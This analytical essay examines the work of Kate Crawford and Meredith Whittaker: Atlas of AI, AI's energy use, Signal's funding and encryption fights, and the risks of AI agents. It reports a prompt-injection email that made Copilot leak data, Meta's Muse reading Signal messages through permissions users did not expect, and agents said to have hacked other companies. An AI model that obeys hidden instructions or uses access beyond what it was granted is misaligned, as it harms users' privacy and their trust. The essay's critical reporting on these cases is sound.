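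3. *Data* describes how developers came to treat any picture or text they could reach, including police mugshots, as free raw material.
4. *Classification* compares ImageNet's categories with nineteenth-century skull collections, and argues that fixing biased results leaves the power to sort people untouched.
5. *Affect* disputes the science behind affect recognition.
6. *State* uses Edward Snowden's documents and Project Maven to trace how surveillance tools move between spy agencies, companies and police.
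7. *Power*, the conclusion, holds that AI systems mostly strengthen the institutions that can afford them, and calls for people to refuse some uses altogether. A coda covers technology billionaires' plans for space.

The chapter on affect centres on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people in all cultures recognise six basic facial expressions. Crawford traces how his work shaped commercial software. Lyons replied that Ekman never limited human emotions to six, and that most emotion researchers in a survey agreed with some of his main views. This defence of Ekman is fair, but it does not justify the software, because even if people everywhere recognise a posed smile, a smile may be poor evidence of what a job applicant feels. Lyons's research even supports Crawford here. In one study he took part in, 82 per cent of Japanese participants classified a JAFFE pose as anger, but only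 34 per cent of Americans did. The European Union has since banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Reviewers in *Nature*, *Science* and the *New York Review of Books* praised the book. The *Financial Times* and *New Scientist* named it one of the best of the year, and it has appeared in fourteen languages, according to Kate Crawford's website. Lyons's papers are the most detailed criticism of the dataset research behind it. The book also seldom compares AI with what it replaces. For example, software that scores job applicants may be biased, but so may the interviewer it replaces, and Crawford does not ask which is more biased.

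### The carbon estimate

In the first chapter, Crawford cites a 2019 study of language models' carbon emissions by Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Its most famous figure was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank. That is about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. The figure was not typical of training a model, because it was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for a model. Among the models in the study trained without such a search, BERT had the highest emissions, at only about 1,400 pounds, according to MIT Technology Review (2019).

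The estimate was also about 88 times too high. David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley showed this in April 2021 using records from Google, which had run the search. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient chips and data centres than Google's, and had thought the search used full-size models when it used small ones. The corrected figure is about 3 tonnes. Crawford could not have known this, as her book came out that same spring. But Patterson's team also put the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, as Fortune (2021) reported, which is more than even the mistaken estimate.

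Training runs have grown since then. Training GPT-4 took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley compares this with other products, noting that making every iPhone 16 emitted about 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. One training run is small on that scale, so the industry's total is a better measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the growth. Crawford's broader point about AI's heavy energy use has held up much better than the statistic she used to support it.

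### What "neither artificial nor intelligent" denies

The book's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". By "not artificial", Crawford means that AI is a physical thing that depends on minerals, fuel and human work. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that its makers also draw on whatever people say, produce and photograph. All of that is true, and the phrase is a useful correction to talk of software as if it had no physical basis. But "artificial" ordinarily means made by people, so AI is still artificial, just as a bridge is artificial although its steel was once ore.

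Crawford begins her argument that AI is "not intelligent" with Clever Hans, a German horse that was famous around 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's posture and face, and that he rarely got the answer right when the questioner did not know it. Crawford uses the story to warn that a system may seem to reason when it has only picked up cues from people.

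In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Nobody knew those proofs beforehand, so the systems could not have picked them up from a questioner, as Pfungst found Hans did with his answers.

Whether this refutes Crawford depends on how much of her claim was about ability. Part of it was, since she treated comparisons between AI and human intelligence as a recurring kind of hype. But she also wrote that AI systems cannot discern anything without extensive training or preset rules, which is compatible with great ability, since mathematicians need years of training too. In March 2026 she told an audience that AI agents, which carry out tasks in other programs on a user's behalf, were "completely different" from human intelligence and worked by "statistical probability at scale", according to Ahmed (2026)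 in *Fortune*. A proof does not show whether a machine thinks as people do, so it does not refute this version of her claim, but this version also gives no reason to expect weak results from AI.

Crawford's political argument does not depend on denying that AI systems are intelligent. The concentration of power that worries her is more serious if a few companies own systems that can do original mathematics than if those systems only appear intelligent.

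### Five centuries on one wall

*Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) widened the scope from one device to technology and power since 1500. The work took four years to make and is at least 24 metres long and 3 metres high. Its four themes are communication, computation, classification and control. Visitors can follow one thread through the centuries, such as from the printing press to deepfakes, or from the quipu, a set of knotted cords that people in the Andes used to keep accounts, to today's worldwide data systems. They can also read the details up close in two large handmade books and add notes with the pencils beside them.

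*Calculating Empires* opened at the Fondazione Prada in November 2023. It won the European Commission's grand prize for art and science in 2024 and a Silver Lion at the Venice Architecture Biennale in 2025. These are prizes for art and design, so they are not evidence that its account of history is accurate.

Crawford and Joler say *Calculating Empires* shows how colonialism, militarisation, automation and enclosure "still subjugate", but it is hard to show this with a map of links. In *Anatomy of an AI System* most of the links are physical, and an investigator with access to the suppliers could check whether a given smelter's metal ends up in an Echo. A link between a colonial census and a modern database might mean that one led to the other, that both met a similar need, or only that they look alike. To show that one led to the other, a historian would have to explain how the influence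 travelled and look at cases that do not fit, such as states that kept detailed records without building an empire. Crawford told her 2026 audience the project had made clear to her that history is about who has the power to set the rules. Because she and Joler chose the entries, the map can illustrate that conclusion but not test it.

The Sloan Foundation supported the map through Knowing Machines, a group of scientists, artists and legal scholars that Crawford leads. The group studies how developers train AI systems, which continues the work on ImageNet. Its *Models All the Way Down* (2024), by Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp, examines LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images. People had checked ImageNet's pictures, but LAION's makers used an earlier AI model to decide which images matched their captions, so any skew in that model could pass into systems trained on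 the collection.

### Slop, agents and Microsoft

In September 2025 Crawford applied the idea of extraction to "slop", the cheap AI-generated pictures, videos and text that now fill social media. *Eating the Future* (Crawford, 2025) describes a kind of metabolism in which companies feed human work into their models, burn energy to process it and release synthetic material onto the web, where they collect it again as training data. Platforms pay for the result, with Instagram reportedly giving creators about $120 per million views whether or not a person made the video.

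Crawford is careless with numbers in the essay. She writes that AI will use as much electricity by 2030 as Japan does now, but the International Energy Agency's forecast was for all data centres. She says that Public Domain 12M, an image collection, has 12.4 billion images, when it has 12.4 million. She says that an AI query takes at least ten times as much power as a web search. Google had reported the month before that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than Google's 2009 figure for a search.

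Her prediction that AI will "eat itself" is doubtful too. It rests on experiments in which models got worse after training mostly on other models' output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the decline stops if developers add this output to the human data instead of replacing the human data with it. Models have also kept improving since the essay appeared. Her account of the money behind slop does not depend on this prediction and is more convincing.

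At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Crawford said that when an AI agent causes harm, its designer, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the user can each blame another. She called this "accountability laundering" and proposed "accountability forensics", meaning systems that trace where each decision was made. This proposal is more practical than much of her earlier work, because a company can keep a record of an agent's actions, though legislators or courts would still have to decide who is liable. Crawford also warned at the congress that agents able to read every draft and deleted picture would upend privacy, a concern Whittaker shares.

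Crawford's corporate affiliation is less clear than it was when AI Now printed its founders' company jobs on a title page. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Kate Crawford*, lists her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research and a professor at the University of Southern California. In November 2026 her website listed the professorship, a visiting chair in Paris and two fellowships for the year, but no post at Microsoft. She may have left Microsoft in the meantime or omitted the job from her website. The affiliation matters because Microsoft is one of the largest operators of the data centres whose use of power and water she criticises.

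## Whittaker at the Federal Trade Commission and Signal

In November 2021, Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made Whittaker a senior adviser on AI. The FTC enforces US consumer-protection and competition law. It has no special powers over AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A company that lies about what its software can do is deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

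The commission can also make a company delete both a model and the data used to build it. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition software built from customers' pictures. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

It is hard to tell how much of the FTC's work came from Whittaker. An adviser can draft and argue, but only the commissioners vote, and they had settled the Everalbum case before she arrived. In June 2022 the commission warned Congress that AI tools for finding harmful content were often inaccurate and biased and could encourage more surveillance. That August it began work on rules for "commercial surveillance". Both steps fit Whittaker's published views, but they also fit those of Khan, who had made her name with a 2017 article on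 Amazon's power. Khan left the FTC in 2025 without issuing the rules. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now also advised the agency, so Khan got much of her advice on AI from people who already agreed with each other.

### Paying for a messenger without selling data

Whittaker left the FTC in September 2022 to become president of Signal, a messaging service that uses end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and receiver can read a message. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's co-founder, had stepped down as chief executive that January, and Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, was serving as interim chief executive. Signal created the post of president for Whittaker, who was already on its board. She was to guide its strategy, speak for it in public and make it financially sustainable.

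Signal was hard to fund because it carries no advertising and sells no data. In November 2023 Whittaker and her colleague Joshua Lund published its costs. Infrastructure came to about $14 million a year, including $6 million for the text messages that confirm new users' phone numbers, twice what Signal spent on servers. About 50 employees cost another $19 million, and Whittaker and Lund expected the total to reach $50 million a year by 2025. Signal relies on donations and depends heavily on one rich founder, Acton, who provided the first $50 million in 2018.

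Signal still depends on large technology companies. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Signal went down too. Whittaker replied to critics that Signal had no realistic alternative, because only a few companies run computing networks large enough for a worldwide calling service. Encryption prevents Amazon from reading the messages that pass through its servers.

Signal publishes its code so that outsiders can check its promises, much as M-Lab did with its measurements. In the World Economic Forum's *Privacy is 'the most valuable right of all', says Signal's president* (2025), Whittaker said that anyone making claims about privacy and security needs to "let people examine the basis" for them. Court orders provide another check. Signal (2026) described a US grand jury subpoena covering 37 phone numbers, limited to the dates each account was created and last connected. Seven of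 the numbers had no account, and Signal had no data from the relevant period for another 24. It provided dates for the remaining six.

### Laws that would scan messages

Several governments want services to search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Services cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, so the usual proposal is client-side scanning. Software on the phone checks each picture against a list of known abuse images before the app encrypts it, and reports any matches.

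Whittaker rejects this as a back door under another name. In February 2023 she told the BBC that Signal "would absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if British law forced it to weaken its encryption. Britain passed the Online Safety Act that year, giving the regulator the power to require scanning, although a minister said the regulator would use it only when suitable technology existed. In 2025 Whittaker made a similar threat to withdraw Signal from the European Union. That November the EU's member governments agreed on a version of their bill without compulsory scanning.

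Supporters of scanning argue that encryption hides evidence of child sexual abuse. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from companies that had scanned their own services. Many reports concern copies of the same picture, so the total doesn't show how many victims there were, but some reports have led police to children who were being abused at the time. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence technologists, argued in 2022 that careful design could make client-side scanning safe.

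A phone cannot determine the purpose of a list of forbidden images. A government that can add abuse pictures to the list can also add a protest poster, and users cannot inspect it. Whittaker's objection is well founded, but she has less to offer on the alternatives. WhatsApp, which also encrypts messages, still sends in more than a million reports a year, drawing on user complaints and unencrypted material such as profile pictures. Signal deliberately keeps almost no such material, so its privacy protections hinder investigators more than WhatsApp's do.

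### AI and the surveillance business

Whittaker sees running Signal and criticising AI as parts of the same work, because she regards AI as a product of the surveillance business model. Companies that sold targeted advertising gathered records of what people did online and built huge data centres to process them. When neural networks, a decades-old technique, took off around 2012, these companies already had the data and computing power to use them. They could then sell AI built on that advantage, and AI gave them a reason to collect more data.

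The history supports Whittaker on computing power better than on personal data. Three academics made the 2012 breakthrough with two gaming graphics cards and ImageNet, whose pictures came from web searches, not advertising profiles. OpenAI and Anthropic did not start as advertising companies, and they trained their early models largely on public web pages and books. But both had to get computing power and billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, the dependence she had described in "The Steep Cost of Capture".

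One possible answer to that dependence is "open" AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West examined this idea in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", published in *Nature* in November 2024. They pointed out that companies use "open" for very different things. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but not the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, published its data and code as well. Even then, a user still needs costly chips, human labour to prepare data, and programming tools that Meta and Google largely shaped. Widder, Whittaker and West concluded that openness lets people inspect and reuse a model but does not by itself spread power.

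They were right about the cost of training a leading model from scratch, but they gave less weight to how much a small organisation can do with a model someone else has trained. Two months after the article appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and a business could run it without sending any data to Meta, Google or DeepSeek. Marlinspike has since built a private chatbot on open models.

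### The case against AI agents

Since 2025 Whittaker's main target has been AI agents. Her argument has four steps:

1. An agent needs broad access. To arrange a dinner it may have to read a calendar, search the web, pay a deposit and write to friends. At a conference in Helsinki, as reported in Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker said that such access to Signal "really nullifies our reason for being".
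2. The agent reads messages after decryption. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the receiving phone has to turn it back into readable text, and an agent that can see the screen sees that text.
3. The text then leaves the app's protection. The agent may store it in a database on the device or send it to a company's server, and Signal controls neither.
4. An attacker can turn the agent against its user. In a "prompt injection", someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent, which takes in the user's orders and the page alike as text, obeys it. hapticpaper's *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026) reports that Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari saw agents as a single place where such attacks could do outsized damage.

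Researchers at Aim Security had already demonstrated the fourth step in 2025, when they showed that one email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customer who had been harmed. Owners can also expose an agent through carelessness. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* describes agents that trust any connection from their own computer. If the owner puts a relay program in front of such an agent, outside traffic can appear to come from that computer, and strangers can get in.

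The best evidence for the first three steps came in November 2026. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters that Muse, Meta's agent, had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal. The employee did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which often show the text of a message.

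Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and AI Now. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings. It did not use Meta's own tool for connecting apps in either case. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

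Signal and AI Now both had an interest in the result, but Meta's employees had found the problem first. Muse accessed Signal text through device permissions, without needing to break Signal's encryption. Meta's reply is compatible with the complaint, since a person can grant permission to read notifications without realising that this includes private messages. The same requests failed on an iPhone, and Apple has since restricted the route on Macs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). This suggests that operating system designers can prevent much of the harm.

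### Do errors add up?

Whittaker also argues that agents are too unreliable to be given such access. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a ten-step task without an error about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a thirty-step task 21 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes them. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so more of the easy tasks are free of error than the formula predicts. Fixing errors makes an even bigger difference. If an agent notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, its lasting errors fall from 5 to 1 per cent per step, and its chance of completing thirty steps rises from 21 to 74 per cent.

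Agents in 2026 do recover from mistakes. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents unexpectedly hacked other companies, as Paul notes, and a break-in usually takes many steps, many of which fail at first. The formula has therefore failed as a forecast of what agents can do. It is a better guide when the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong, or when nobody can undo the action, such as sending a private message to the wrong person. Muse, for example, gave some users made-up information about purchases, which no error message would have corrected.

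Whittaker's privacy argument also applies to reliable agents. People will give more access to an agent that works well, and it can do more with what it reads.

### How Signal blocks the screen

Signal's first defence was against Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the contents searchable. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after protests about security and brought it back a year later. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* that Recall could keep a copy of a message the sender had set to disappear.

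Microsoft gave app developers no simple way to opt out, so Signal used a copy-protection method from the film industry. As jlund (2025) explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, Signal marked its window as copyright-protected video, so Windows left it blank in every screenshot. This also blocked screenshots that users wanted to take, and could interfere with screen readers for people with poor sight. Signal let users turn the protection off after a warning.

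On 20 November 2026 Signal extended the approach to the assistants that Apple and Google build into phones. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, called the way companies were adding agents to operating systems "an existential threat to Signal". The protection differs from one system to another:

| System | What Signal does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Blanks its window in all screenshots by default | Files on the computer |
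| iPhone (iOS 27) | Blocks all screenshots of the app by default | Files on the phone |
| Android | Blocks screenshots once it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen | Assistants it fails to detect; notifications |
| Mac | No block, because Signal has found no reliable way to make one | The screen itself |

On Android, Signal waits for an assistant before blocking screenshots because many manufacturers' versions of the system do not tell an app when someone tries to take one. A permanent block would therefore make users' own screenshots fail without explanation. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) adds that a user who turns the protection back off will not see the prompt again for 90 days.

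The block would not have stopped Muse on Android, because Muse read notifications there, not the screen. Users can prevent this by setting Signal to leave message text out of notifications, but they can't control other people's devices. If one member of a group uses a Mac or has turned the protection off, an agent on that device may read what everybody wrote.

Whittaker therefore asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to keep AI out of their apps, covering files and notifications as well as the screen, without disabling ordinary functions. She also asked the companies to publish how their agents get and process data, which Signal's engineers had spent months trying to work out. She wrote that Google and Apple were talking to Signal about it. Microsoft and Google declined to comment for *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect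 data* (Smalley, 2026), and Apple did not immediately respond.

Apple had already partly conceded by letting users exclude chosen apps from Siri in iOS 27.2, as Klosowski (2026) reported in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Google's assistant has no such option, so users who want to stop it from reading Signal automatically have to turn off automatic screen reading for every app.

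### Who should decide what an agent reads?

Many people find agents useful enough to accept some risk. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* that Google's Gemini can already order food and book rides in other companies' apps. More than 10 million people downloaded Muse within about two months, and around a quarter of those with accounts use it on any given day. A person who cannot see well may want an assistant to read messages aloud, and people have always been free to show a friend a message they received.

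Whittaker answers that one person makes the choice but it affects everybody in the conversation. This is a good reason to keep agents out by default, but a weaker reason to give developers the final word. A shop could use the opt-out she proposes to keep customers' agents from comparing prices, and some banks and retailers already block agents. Apple's list leaves the decision with the phone's owner, but protects only people who find the setting. Signal's own method, which is on by default but can be turned off, is a reasonable compromise between the two.

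Marlinspike has tried to show that AI itself can be private. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) describes Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, whose conversations only the user can read. The user's device encrypts each question, and a sealed part of the server's processor, which the operator cannot see into, decrypts and answers it. The device can first check that the server is running the code Confer has published. Users still have to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have broken such sealed areas before.

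Whittaker calls this kind of design an incomplete solution because the company that provides it still decides how much privacy to promise. That objection applies more strongly to Apple or Google, whose phones people already own, than to a chatbot they can avoid. Confer does not settle the argument about agents, because it protects what a user chooses to type, while Whittaker's complaint is about messages that other people wrote and never agreed to share with a machine.

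### The dispute over extinction

In the autumn of 2026, the public argument about AI was mostly about human extinction, a larger issue than privacy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned in September that AI could cause it. Other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

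In a BBC interview that October, Whittaker said that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis, according to the Serbian edition, *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026). She called the risk from AI very real but dismissed the horror stories as the talk of excited boys. Mohan (2026) reports in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* that she sees careless use as the danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that she had also stressed in June that chatbots are not sentient.

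Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, had expressed the opposite view a month before the BBC interview. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Many other researchers also see a risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent.

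A survey of opinion cannot show that the risk is real, and nobody has a tested method for calculating the probability of an unprecedented event. Whittaker is right to distrust precise forecasts, but without such a method she cannot know that the risk is negligible either. A system can pursue a goal in a harmful way without having feelings, so it makes little difference whether chatbots are sentient.

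Her own evidence also suggests that careless use and loss of control overlap. Muse, trying to be helpful, used permissions for purposes its users had not expected. Researchers who fear a catastrophe worry about the same behaviour in much more capable systems, and the agents that hacked other companies went further than Muse. Stricter limits on what agents can access would reduce both dangers, but an opt-out for messaging apps would not contain an agent that breaks out of its developer's tests.
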